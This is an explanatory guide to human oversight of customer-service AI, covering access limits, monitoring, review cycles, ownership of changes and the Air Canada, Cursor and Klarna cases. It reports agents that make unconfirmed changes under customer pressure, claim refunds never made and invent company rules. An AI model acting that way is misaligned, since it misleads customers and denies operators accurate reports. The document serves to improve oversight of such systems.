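# Human oversight of customer-facing AI: reviewing real conversations, handling exceptions and assigning responsibility

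## What operators need to know about an AI system that serves customers

Customer-facing AI is software that answers a company's customers in ordinary language and, in many recent systems, acts on their accounts. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes replies by predicting text one fragment at a time. Older chatbots led customers through menus of fixed answers. Most Australian retailers still use that kind, according to the trade publication Inside Retail, but chains such as Woolworths, Kmart and Bunnings have started introducing assistants that run on language models and accept open-ended questions. An agent is a model that can also call tools, which are other programs that do tasks such as looking up an order or paying a refund.

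The operator is the business that provides such a system to its customers, including the staff who run it. It runs an AI workflow, which consists of the model, its written instructions, the data and tools it can use, the rules for bringing in a person, and the people who then take over. A fault in any of these parts results in a wrong answer or action for the customer, and a court may hold the business to it. Human oversight means finding and correcting these faults and, if necessary, switching the system off.

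An operator can't oversee an AI system without knowing some basic facts about its own workflow. Suppose an online shop sells household goods, and its AI support agent answers delivery questions and may refund up to $50 per order without approval. The shop could write down what it needs to know on one page.

| Matter | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and measure | Answer delivery questions and settle small refunds. Count replies that match the carrier's record, refunds that follow the shop's rules, and customers who write again about the same order within a week. |
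| Data access | Reads the orders, tracking and refund history of the customer in the chat. Can create a refund and change nothing else. Has its own login, separate from any employee's. |
| Boundaries | The refund software rejects anything above $50 per order. The instructions forbid safety, legal and repair advice. |
| Exception paths | Larger refunds, injuries, suspected fraud and requests for a person go to the returns desk, within five minutes by day and by 10 a.m. after a night. |
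| Monitoring | Staff read a sample of conversations every week. Alerts go out daily on refund totals and failed tool calls. |
| Ownership of changes | The head of customer service approves every change and can stop the agent. |

Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre, in its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), advises businesses to keep this kind of record, which it calls an AI register, for every AI system they have. Its list of what to record also includes test results, the model's origin and updates, and the dates of past reviews.

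The purpose is the easiest entry to write badly. "Better customer service" is too vague to check, but an operator can check whether the delivery dates the system gives match the carrier's record. The self-service rate, the share of requests closed without a person, is the most convenient measure because the chat software tracks it automatically. But it includes customers who gave up, so the shop counts customers who write again.

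### Data access and the Drift thefts

For each kind of record, the shop has to decide whether the agent may read it, whether it may change it, and whose credentials it uses. Too much access is dangerous, but too little also causes errors. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that the user requests and that look valid, but that break company policy because the agent cannot see the deciding fact. Suppose the shop's phone desk refunded a broken lamp yesterday in a system the agent cannot access. If the customer asks again today, the agent will issue a second refund, and rewording its instructions would not prevent this.

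Credentials deserve more attention than they get. A program usually enters another company's system with a token, a string of characters that gives access to whoever holds it. In August 2025 an intruder used tokens stolen from Drift, a website chat product of the software firm Salesloft, to enter the accounts that Drift's customers held with Salesforce, a service for keeping customer records. The intruder exported support cases, user lists and sales data in bulk. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the thefts, dates them from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

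Salesloft traced the theft to its own account on GitHub, a site where firms store code. Intruders had entered the account between March and June. According to the company statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, they then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Salesforce's core platform had no flaw. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google widened its warning to every token connected to Drift, because intruders had also used some to get into email accounts.

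Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, described how the breach affected it. Visitors to its website used Drift to get in touch, and the chat tool's credential also gave access to Cloudflare's customer support cases. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of those cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare did not learn of the breach until 23 August, three days after Salesloft revoked the connections. It then searched the copied text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them; it saw no sign of misuse. "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use," the company wrote, and it advised others to give each outside tool only the access it needs.

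Nobody had to trick a chatbot to do this, and a person who read every Drift conversation that month would have found nothing wrong. The invented shop's protection comes instead from a token that can read orders and create capped refunds but cannot export the customer list, and from an up-to-date list of the suppliers that hold such tokens.

### Boundaries in the instructions and in the software

A boundary is a limit on what the AI may say, read or do. The shop could put its $50 refund limit in the AI's instructions or in the refund software. If the instructions say "never refund more than $50", the model bases its reply on both that sentence and everything the customer types. Six messages about a ruined birthday could therefore make it more likely to offer a larger refund. The model will usually keep to the limit, but nothing guarantees it. The refund software compares the requested amount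 with the limit and rejects $51 whatever anyone has written in the chat. Ordinary business software builds its rules into code like this, as *AgenTest* (2026) points out, while an agent's rules are often scattered across instructions and tool descriptions with no fixed check behind them.

Tests with simulated customers give an idea of how often a written instruction fails. In *Concordat* (2026), agents were told to get the customer's confirmation before changing a record. They obeyed when the customers cooperated. When the customers grew impatient, an agent running on Haiku, the small model in Anthropic's Claude line, made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, and one running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. One customer wanted cheaper seats for a family and told the agent to stop asking and get on with it, and the agent created a booking nobody had requested. When software enforced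 the rule, neither model made any unconfirmed changes.

These are small or ageing models, and stronger ones do better but are still unreliable. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, scored about 72% when the policy appeared only in its instructions. It made errors both on requests it should have refused and on requests it should have carried out. Agents can also fail when they have the rule. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), agents retrieved the company's current policy on outage compensation in nearly every trial. Once the customer pushed, two of the three set-ups completed the required credit step in only 20 of 30 trials, and the third in 14.

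An operator that checks only results may never notice that the AI made an unconfirmed change. In the first of *Concordat*'s Haiku runs under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned full marks because the database happened to end in the right state.

Software, however, can enforce only rules that it can check and that someone thought to write. If a $50 cap applies to each refund instead of each order, the agent could pay out $50 three times for one lamp. Checking the amount is easy, but it won't show whether the customer agreed or said that the lamp arrived broken, because those facts are in the conversation. *PolicyGuard* has a second language model read the conversation before each change, which helps, but that model can also misjudge. In the customer-service tests of *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), checking every action added less than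 7% to running time and less than 4% to the cost of the model. The extra work for staff is a bigger concern than speed or price. *Concordat* lists 13 runs that only the unrestrained agent passed, and in 11 of them the restrained agent had refused repeatedly and then sent the customer to a person.

What an agent says is harder to limit than what it does, because its replies don't pass through a system, such as refund software, that can block them. When a customer in Queensland asked the AI assistant of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, how to replace the plug on an extension cord, it gave six steps, according to Internet Retailing's *Bunnings addresses ‘illegal advice’ from its AI chatbot*. The Queensland Government's *Don’t do your own electrical work* lists that job as work for a licensed electrician, with penalties of up to $40,000 for an individual who does it without a licence.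 Customers can legally buy the plug, but shops must sell it with a warning sign, including online, according to WorkSafe Queensland's *Don't DIY warning signs*. The trade therefore had a rule for selling plugs long before anyone wrote instructions for a chatbot.

Bunnings replied that it had safeguards and tests, and that any AI model carries a small risk of an unexpected response. It then made two corrections. The assistant is now supposed to refer questions about electrical, plumbing and other licensed work to a qualified tradesperson, and a notice above the chat box says that its advice is general. The referral rule sets a real limit, but it works only if the system recognises that a question involves licensed work, and customers don't always use the word "electrical". The notice relies on customers to judge when general advice isn't enough.

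### Exception paths

An exception is a situation that the workflow was not built to handle, or must not handle without a person. The operator needs an exception path for each kind of exception, which specifies what triggers the path, who receives the case, with what information and how fast. Inside Retail would require a handover, the transfer of the conversation to a person, for anything that involves refunds, consumer guarantees, safety advice or a large financial commitment. The invented shop is less strict and lets its agent settle small refunds alone, with a $50 limit that is in effect the most the shop accepts losing on one mistake.

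Operators tend to think most about when the agent should hand a conversation to a person, and too little about who will receive it. If a customer reports at two in the morning that a heater has caught fire, a transfer to the returns desk will reach nobody. The shop needs a number that somebody answers at night for injuries and fires. For everything else, the agent should open a case and tell the customer what time a person will reply. The person who picks up the case needs the order, the transcript and above all any promise the agent has already made, or the customer will have to start again. If the software records the reason for each handover, the shop gets a running list of what its agent cannot do.

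### Monitoring

Operators still need to monitor an AI system after launch, even if they tested it beforehand. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons: controlled tests leave out much of what real users do, and a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. These are also reasons to read real conversations soon after launch. Staff write test questions based on what they expect customers to ask, and an undetected fault recurs for every customer whose question triggers it.

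Report AI 800-4 comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its staff began with 23 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for federal experts, outside experts and a larger consortium. They followed references and participants' suggestions until they had 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the staff sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. Rao and colleagues mention over 250 participants, though the attendance figures they list (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it contains no measurements of how often systems fail.

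It divides monitoring into six categories, which for the invented shop come out roughly like this:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended: do its delivery dates match the carrier's?
- operations, or whether the service stays up: does the tracking tool respond on a busy Monday?
- human factors, or how people and the system get on: do customers know that they are talking to software?
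- security against attack and misuse: has anyone talked the agent into showing another customer's order?
- compliance with laws and rules: does it describe refund rights correctly?
- large-scale impacts, or wide effects on people: do some groups of customers fare worse than others?

The gaps it found are mostly in information that an operator would hope to look up. There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, no agreed way to set a baseline or decide what deviation from it should trigger action, and few channels for companies to learn of each other's incidents. Operators see little of what goes on inside a supplier's model. Researchers have barely studied how customers change their behaviour in response to an AI system, and hardly anyone knows how to measure whether it benefits people. Rao and colleagues separately list known obstacles, such as logs held in different systems and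 a shortage of reliable correct answers for comparison. Customer surveys are a weak substitute, since one participant expected people to ignore pop-up questions unless they were unhappy.

With no standard to follow, the shop must decide for itself where to put its people. They can act at three points.

A person can approve an action before it takes effect. For example, the AI agent prepares a $180 refund and an employee releases it, so the employee can stop a wrong payment before it is sent. But approval doesn't correct what the agent has already told the customer. It also makes everyone wait, which is unreasonable for a $4 postage refund, and people who approve hundreds of correct requests in a row tend to stop looking closely.

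In live supervision, a person can watch the conversation and take over. A supervisor who sees the plug instructions appear can step in before the customer follows them. This requires staff on duty for as long as the agent runs. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre rates a chatbot as low risk when it answers simple questions in business hours and an employee can monitor it. It considers the risk higher when the chatbot runs day and night without oversight and takes harder questions. Rao and colleagues cite a researcher's warning that people may be unable to keep up with live monitoring at scale, and workshop participants raised the cost.

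A person can review conversations after they end. This is too late to protect the customer in question from a mistake, although the shop can still apologise and pay compensation. Review can catch faults that set off no alarm, such as a wrong delivery date that the AI gave politely and the customer thanked it for. It also reveals patterns that nobody could see in a single chat. Review takes hours of skilled reading and shows staff customers' addresses and complaints, so the shop has to decide who may read the conversations.

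Reading alone changes nothing, so a review needs a fixed cycle. One fault, the invented delivery date, can show how it goes:

1. Sample. The reviewer draws conversations at random from the past week and adds a second pile of likely trouble: handovers, refunds just under $50, customers who wrote back. The random pile matters because people who believed a wrong answer don't complain. How many to draw is a question of its own.
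2. Read each conversation next to the shop's records. A chat in which the agent confirms a refund looks perfect until the reader opens the ledger and finds no refund there, a fault known as false success.
3. Label each failure with one line on the earliest thing that went wrong: "promised Thursday, carrier gave no date".
4. Group the labels and count them. Say that 11 of 20 failures turn out to be invented dates.
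5. Correct the cause. Here the tracking tool returns a target date even for parcels that have stalled. Repairing the tool removes the fault, whereas a new line in the instructions about being careful with dates would leave it to chance.
6. Add a test. *AgenTest* writes business rules in a form that suits this: given a stalled parcel, when the customer asks about it, then the reply contains no date. The shop runs the test before every later change.
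7. Check again. The reviewer runs all the old tests and, a week later, reads fresh conversations, because an agent that has stopped inventing dates may also have stopped giving the real ones.

An automated judge is a language model that scores conversations against written criteria. It can review far more conversations than a human reader can, but its scores mean little until someone compares them with human labels for the same conversations. The questions that Rao and colleagues leave open include how to balance automated scoring with human review.

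### Who owns a change

One workshop participant asked NIST's staff, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The invented shop needs a workflow owner, a named person who approves changes to the workflow and can stop it. Changes can be hard to recognise because many don't look like work on the AI.

The clearest example is a new model version, which produces different text from the same shop instructions. A request to keep replies short, for instance, may lead it to leave out the line about return postage. Suppliers release versions on their own timetable, and workshop participants told NIST that it was hard to check new features before they went live. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre wants suppliers to set out in writing their obligations to downstream businesses, including telling them about changes to the model.

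An edited policy page is easier to miss. The agent looks up the returns page whenever a customer asks about returns. If the marketing team changes "30 days" to "60 days" in December and forgets to change it back in January, the agent goes on promising 60. Changes to tools can also cause errors. If the finance team rewrites the refund program to count in cents, the agent still sends 40 for a $40 refund, and the customer receives 40 cents. Neither team had reason to think of the agent, so its owner has to be told about such edits beforehand. The tests from the review cycle can then run before the edit takes effect, and a dated entry in the register lets a reviewer connect later failures with the edit.

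In its shorter edition for small organisations, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks for a specific person to be accountable for every AI system. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which guides the Australian government's own use of technology, warns against the opposite mistake, that of giving one person everything. The DTA's *1. Basic information*, a page of guidance for government teams that assess an AI project, separates the people who:

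- decide on the system and its scope
- design and maintain it
- act on its outputs
- start and stop it in normal operation
- monitor its performance and safety
- stop it in an emergency
- govern its data.

It advises agencies to spread these roles over several officers where feasible. An earlier draft, the DTA's *9. Accountability*, listed only three roles, for the use of outputs, monitoring and data, and recommended that one person not hold all of them. The list did not include the authority to stop the system. The DTA tested the draft framework with 21 volunteer agencies in late 2024, according to its *About the AI impact assessment tool*, and revised it after their comments.

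The DTA wrote this list for government and stresses that it creates no new duties, so a shop would adopt it by choice. A good reason to do so is that whoever approved a change will be inclined to judge its results generously, and a manager whose bonus depends on the self-service rate has little reason to look for customers who gave up. The two Australian bodies don't really conflict here, since one person can answer for the whole workflow while others are responsible for parts of it. In the shop, the head of customer service owns the workflow, a quality lead from another team runs the review, and the IT manager looks after the data and the tokens. Whoever is on duty controls the emergency switch, because the agent keeps running at night when the head of customer service is asleep.

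## Air Canada and Cursor: who answers for a support bot's wrong statement

By the time a workflow owner corrects a fault, the AI may already have told customers something untrue, and somebody has to bear the cost. An Air Canada passenger bore it for fifteen months before a tribunal ordered the airline to pay. In 2025, the support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, invented a rule. The company apologised within days, but some customers had already left. In both cases, a customer found the error.

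### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The bot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the lower rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes these events.

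In the bot's reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page called "Bereavement travel", which contradicted the bot by stating that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt relied on the bot and bought a ticket to Toronto for the next day for $794.98 (all sums are in Canadian dollars), and five days later bought a ticket home for $845.38. Moffatt had also phoned the airline on 11 November, and an employee had put the bereavement fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee said anything about when to apply.

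Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline into February. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the bot's answer. Three days later an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the bot. The airline still refused the refund. Air Canada later told the tribunal that it had provided a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt said they had not accepted it.

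Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from the documents, without an oral hearing, and ruled on 14 February 2024. Moffatt had not named a legal ground, so Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. A business commits this wrong when it carelessly gives someone false information and that person reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. The claimant has to show that each of five elements is more likely than not:

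1. Duty of care. Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service, and that commercial relationship was enough to create the duty.
2. An untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement. The bot said that customers could apply after they had travelled, and the policy said that they could not.
3. Negligence. The airline had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. It gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers found that it had not taken that care.
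4. Reasonable reliance. Moffatt bought the tickets because of the bot's answer and had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. Damage. Moffatt said that they would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Rivers believed this because Moffatt had looked into the reduced fares beforehand and pursued the refund diligently afterwards.

To calculate the loss, Rivers used the $380 fare from the phone call, because Air Canada was in the best position to prove a different figure and had offered none. He then added the taxes and fixed charges that also applied to bereavement tickets, which made the proper price of both flights $979.48 and the damages $650.88. He put Moffatt's total payment at $1,630.36, but the two tickets add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 too low. With interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125, Air Canada had to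 pay $812.02.

### Why the airline's defences failed

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect describing the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The famous "separate legal entity" phrase is therefore the tribunal's paraphrase, although PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an overview by a payments news outlet, presents the idea as something the airline told Moffatt.

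The airline's actual argument was broader and even harder to defend, since it would have covered employees on the phone as well as the bot. A company can only communicate through its staff and systems, so if it answered for neither, it would not be responsible for anything it told customers. A chatbot also has no money and nobody can sue it, so the customer would be left with the loss. Rivers reasoned more simply that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a bot.

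The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. This was perhaps its best point, because the page was one click away. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. The chatbot's reply was also complete, with a deadline and the name of a form. People usually follow a link like that to learn more, and few would suspect that it contradicts what they have just read.

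Air Canada's third defence relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but the airline did not submit the relevant part. Rivers therefore held that it had not proved a contractual defence, without deciding whether the terms would have protected it. A company that does submit its terms might do better.

### What the ruling settles

The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, in Canada or abroad. According to *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, in the Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine*, small claims court probably won't set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

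The ruling also doesn't establish that the bot used a language model. Rivers described it only as an automated system that provides information in response to a person's input, which could also describe a menu-driven bot. Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If someone at the airline had written the bot's answer in advance, comparing it once with the policy page would have exposed the error. A language model might answer correctly nineteen times and incorrectly the twentieth, so meeting the same duty of care would take more work.

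The ruling may still persuade other courts because it needed little new law. An article on chatbot liability from Mondaq, a legal news service, warns American companies that *Moffatt* does not bind US courts, but notes that Rivers used only traditional principles of care, reliance and loss. Courts elsewhere could apply their own versions of these principles without citing him.

Later coverage has sometimes made broader claims. PYMNTS wrote in July 2026 that "courts, regulators and insurers now agree" that a company is responsible for what its model says, but *Moffatt* is the only judgment the article discusses. Its next example, Cursor, is a dispute that took place on Reddit rather than in court.

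### Cursor's invented device limit

Cursor is a program that helps people write code, made by the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025 some users found that logging in on one computer ended their session on another. One of them, who posted on Reddit as BrokenToasterOven, emailed customer support and quickly got an answer signed "Sam". It said that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but no such rule existed. The user did not suspect that Sam was a bot, according to Ars Technica's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025).

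Other Reddit users took the email as official confirmation of a new policy, which mattered to them because many programmers work on several machines every day. Some called the rule "asinine" and said they were cancelling, according to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*. The number who actually left is unknown. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, mentions reports of cancellations but gives no figure, and Cursor did not reply to Fortune, which published her article.

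Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, corrected the statement on Reddit, writing "Hey! We have no such policy" and blaming "a front-line AI support bot". The logouts were real, and he said at first that the company was investigating whether a recent change to session security had caused them. In a later statement on the discussion site Hacker News, he traced them to a race condition on slow connections, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* relays that statement from The Register. The company refunded the user and began to label the AI's replies to support emails.

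Besides prompting cancellations, the false rule made a real bug look like policy. Customers who believe the logouts are deliberate have no reason to report them, so the engineers hear less about the bug.

Cursor's error would also have been harder to catch than Air Canada's. A reviewer who compared the Air Canada bot's answer with the airline's policy page would have seen the contradiction. Cursor had no device rule, so there was no page for its bot's answer to contradict. To find this kind of error, a reviewer has to look for the source of each rule in a reply and count any rule without one as a failure. The operator can also test for it before launch by having staff ask about matters on which the company has no policy. The bot passes if it says it doesn't know or hands the conversation over to a person.

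The new label shows customers that an answer came from a machine, which might have made BrokenToasterOven doubt the email. But the label does not stop the bot from inventing a rule, and by itself it does not bring a person into the conversation.

### Where the exception paths failed

Air Canada's staff had several chances to correct the bot's mistake. The employee on the phone could have explained the deadline, but Moffatt already had an answer from the bot and no reason to ask again. Staff had another chance when he applied for the refund. They checked his application against the policy, which is right for an ordinary application but wrong when the airline has misinformed the customer. The airline needed something to alert staff to such cases.

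The screenshot should have been that trigger. The representative who received it understood what had happened and had the fault noted for correction. Air Canada could therefore pass a complaint to the people who maintained the bot, but apparently not to anyone who would compensate the customer. Moffatt had to bring a legal claim, which took another year.

Other customers may have been misled as Moffatt was, since anyone who gave up after the first refusal would never appear in a tribunal's records. According to Mondaq's article, a wrong answer may require the company to find out whether it affected other users. At the invented household shop, the person who confirms that the agent made a false promise would therefore open two tasks besides the repair, one to decide what to pay this customer and one to search the chat records for everyone else who got the same reply.

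At Cursor, nothing seems to have triggered a handover to a person. The bot gave a full and confident answer, and a self-service rate would probably have counted the email as a success. Reddit ended up serving as the exception path, but it worked poorly. Moderators deleted the original post, and the false rule had spread by the time Truell replied. Reports of the same symptom from several customers within a few days would have been a better trigger, since they are more likely to indicate a bug than a misunderstood policy. Another Cursor customer told Goldman that support had sent her the same canned reply several times about an error that never cleared, and that she had stopped using the product. That is one person's account, but software can easily detect a repeated complaint.

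A company can also get into legal trouble when its bot says nothing false. Suppose a bank customer types "That transfer was not mine", and the bot replies with general advice on account security. If the message never reaches the fraud team, the bank may have missed a formal notice. Mondaq's article compares two American rules on such notices. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, a customer can start the bank's error procedure orally or in writing, if the notice is timely and identifies the customer, the account and the suspected error. The bank may ask for written confirmation of an oral notice within 10 business days, but the procedure has already started.

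Regulation Z, which covers credit bills, sets stricter requirements for the customer. The notice must generally be in writing and reach the address the lender has chosen for such notices within 60 days of the first statement with the error. A chat message may not count, so if a bot says "I've opened a dispute for you", the customer may let the 60 days run out. The operator therefore has to decide before launch which phrases send a conversation to which team.

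### Reliance and disclaimers

Rivers found it reasonable for Moffatt to believe what a bot on the airline's own website told him about its fares. Other cases will be less clear. Mondaq's article contrasts a public chatbot that gives office hours with one inside a customer's account that greets the customer by name and states a payment deadline. The customer has far more reason to rely on the second. It also matters whether the bot cites the governing document, flags uncertain answers and can pass a question to a person. The operator makes all of these choices when it designs the workflow.

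By these standards, Cursor's users had good reason to believe Sam's emails, which came from the support address, under a human name and without hedging. But most of them would have had no claim for negligent misrepresentation, because the false rule had cost them no money. A user who bought a second subscription for a second laptop would have a stronger claim. A customer who spends an hour talking the household shop's agent into promising a $5,000 voucher for a late parcel, however, would struggle to show that it was reasonable to believe the promise.

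*Moffatt* gives no guidance on the disclaimers that operators often hope will settle the matter, because Air Canada's defences did not depend on one. Mondaq's article treats a disclaimer as one fact among several. A notice that "answers may contain errors" has less effect when the company puts the bot in its official app, gives it account data, invites serious questions and makes its human staff hard to reach. Mondaq's *Using AI in your business* advises Australian businesses that even the best disclaimer won't give complete protection. A specific notice should work better than a general one. For example, "I can't confirm refund eligibility; the refunds team will reply by noon" tells the customer which answer not to rely on and where to get a better one.

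An operator may also object that its bot had no authority to change the company's terms. That can matter if the customer claims that the bot's promise became part of a contract, but it doesn't defeat a claim that the statement was misleading. In *Moffatt*, Rivers awarded damages for a careless false statement without holding that the bot had changed the fare rules. Because he measured the loss against the bereavement fare, Moffatt still received roughly what the bot had promised.

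### How much care is enough

Rivers had no evidence of any checks to weigh, and he did not say what Air Canada should have done to check its bot. A better-prepared operator could produce its test results, its weekly reviews and the date it last compared the bot's answers with its policies, and argue that it had taken reasonable care even though one answer was wrong. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, and the outcome may well depend on the stakes. Reviewing a weekly sample of conversations might be enough for a bot that gives delivery dates but far too little for one that gives advice on medicines.

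The same records can also be used against the operator. Air Canada knew by 8 February 2023 at the latest that its bot was giving a false rule. If the bot had misled another customer in March, the airline could hardly have called the error unforeseeable. A company that reviews conversations but doesn't fix the faults it finds may be worse off in court than one that never reviewed them, though it would be perverse to stop reviewing for that reason. A negligence claim arises only after a loss, whereas the EU AI Act imposes some duties before any harm occurs.

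Taking care is less of a defence in Australia. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits conduct in trade that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to be, and a business can breach it without intent or carelessness. The prohibition applies whatever technology the business uses, as the law firm Corrs points out in *AI washing and cyber washing*, so an invented answer from a chatbot can be a breach. Corrs puts the penalties for false or misleading representations at up to A$50 million, three times the value gained from the breach, or 30% of adjusted turnover during the breach.

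The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces this law, discussed chatbots in *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (2025). *Chatbots on the front line*, by the law firm Lander & Rogers, summarises the ACCC's position that businesses must make sure what their chatbots tell consumers is consistent with the Consumer Law, and that misleading answers may lead to regulatory action. The firm sees refunds and returns as one of the greatest risks, because the law gives buyers of faulty goods rights that a shop's own policy can't remove, and the ACCC has already taken businesses to task for misstating them. If the household shop's agent tells a customer whose kettle failed after five weeks that returns close after 30 days, it may mislead the customer even if it quotes the shop's policy correctly.

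The regulator's role matters most when each loss is small. Inside Retail reports that Woolworths' shopping assistant, Olive, gave unclear or incorrect answers about basic prices when people tested it. No shopper will go to a tribunal over 40 cents on a carton of milk, but the ACCC can act for all of them. So far this is a warning, not a court ruling. New legislation looks unlikely to be the next step, because the Australian Treasury (2025) reviewed whether the Consumer Law still suited a market with AI and found it largely fit for purpose, as MinterEllison's *Contentious AI* reports.

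### Dividing the loss with the supplier

Most operators buy at least part of their AI workflow from someone else. The customer will normally claim against the operator, because the operator made the statement. Whether the operator can then recover the money from its supplier depends largely on their contract. *Moffatt* did not address this question, because no supplier was a party to the case.

Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees for a fixed period. Suppose the household shop pays $24,000 a year for its agent, and the contract caps liability at one year's fees. A faulty model update then leads the agent to promise a $10 credit to 5,000 customers. If the shop honours the promises, it pays $50,000. Even if the supplier admits fault, it owes the shop at most $24,000, so the shop bears at least $26,000.

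The supplier may well not admit it. It could blame an outdated returns page, while the shop blames the new model version. The outcome then depends on records of the exact reply, the documents the agent retrieved and the model version that ran that day. The cause is harder to trace when several agents pass work to one another, because a small error in one can cause faults in the others that are difficult to observe. The ACCC describes this risk, citing an AI development company. The shop should therefore settle in the contract who keeps these records and for how long, as well as who pays. If the contract also requires notice of model changes, the shop can compare the dates of those changes with the dates of the failures.

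Insurance can cover part of the risk. In May 2025, the London insurance market Lloyd's launched a policy through the start-up Armilla that covers court claims by customers or other parties harmed by an underperforming AI product, according to PYMNTS. Such a policy could have paid Moffatt's damages, but it would not have replaced the subscription income Cursor lost when users left.

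## Klarna: what the number of chats handled leaves out

The bots at Air Canada and Cursor each gave a false answer. The dispute at Klarna is over whether an assistant that closes millions of chats solves the customers' problems, which is harder to see. Klarna is a Swedish bank best known for "buy now, pay later" loans. In February 2024 it published results from the first month of a support assistant that runs on OpenAI's models and can handle refunds, returns and payment questions. OpenAI repeats the claims on its own website, on a page titled *Klarna*.

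| Klarna's claim | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of customer service chats | Volume, and the AI's share of one channel | How many customers got what they needed |
| Work of 700 full-time agents | Volume converted into staff time | How Klarna did the conversion |
| Satisfaction "on par" with human agents | Opinions of customers who gave a rating | How many did, and whether both groups had similar problems |
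| 25% drop in repeat inquiries | Customers who came back | The period, the baseline, and customers who gave up |
| Under 2 minutes to resolve an errand, down from 11 | Speed | What counts as resolved |
| $40 million more profit in 2024 | A forecast, made in February | The actual result |

Klarna reported all of these figures about itself. The first counts the chats that the assistant had, which may include some that a person finished, so it is not quite a self-service rate. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot in 2024, wrote that it recited the documentation and quickly passed him to human support. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that he said it worked "basically as a filter" but praised it for not inventing answers. If Klarna counted chats like his, the AI alone closed fewer than two thirds of chats.

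The figure of 700 agents is an estimate of workload. Seven hundred people who each work 160 hours a month have about three minutes for each of 2.3 million conversations. If every chat had taken 11 minutes of an agent's attention, the AI would have done the work of more than 2,600 people. The 700 agents and the 11 minutes can both be right, since agents often handle several chats at once and the 11 minutes may include waiting. But the estimate doesn't measure whether customers were satisfied.

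The drop in repeat inquiries comes closest to measuring whether the AI helped. Klarna attributed the drop to more accurate handling of customer requests. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported it as a 25% lower error rate, which is a different quantity. A count of repeat inquiries still leaves out customers who believed a wrong answer or gave up.

### The change of course in 2025

In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He also promised customers that there would always be a human if they wanted one. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reports that, shortly before Klarna's shares began trading in New York that September, he said the company had "probably over indexed" on cutting costs and had spent six months correcting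 this.

It is less clear what had got worse. Klarna claimed in its report on the first quarter of 2025 that customer satisfaction had not dropped after it introduced the assistant, according to CX Dive (2025), a customer service trade publication. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and a bot that couldn't handle complicated questions. Both may be true, because an average rating can hold steady while a minority with difficult problems gets poor service. Siemiatkowski may also have meant more than the bot, since he went straight on to say that Klarna would invest in "the quality of the human support", much of which it bought from outside firms.

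Siemiatkowski's promise that customers could reach a person was not entirely new either, since they could already choose a live agent when the assistant launched, according to Chain Store Age. He did not specify how easy that option would be to find or how long customers would then wait, which is what matters to them. The promise is also a company policy, separate from any legal right to reach a person.

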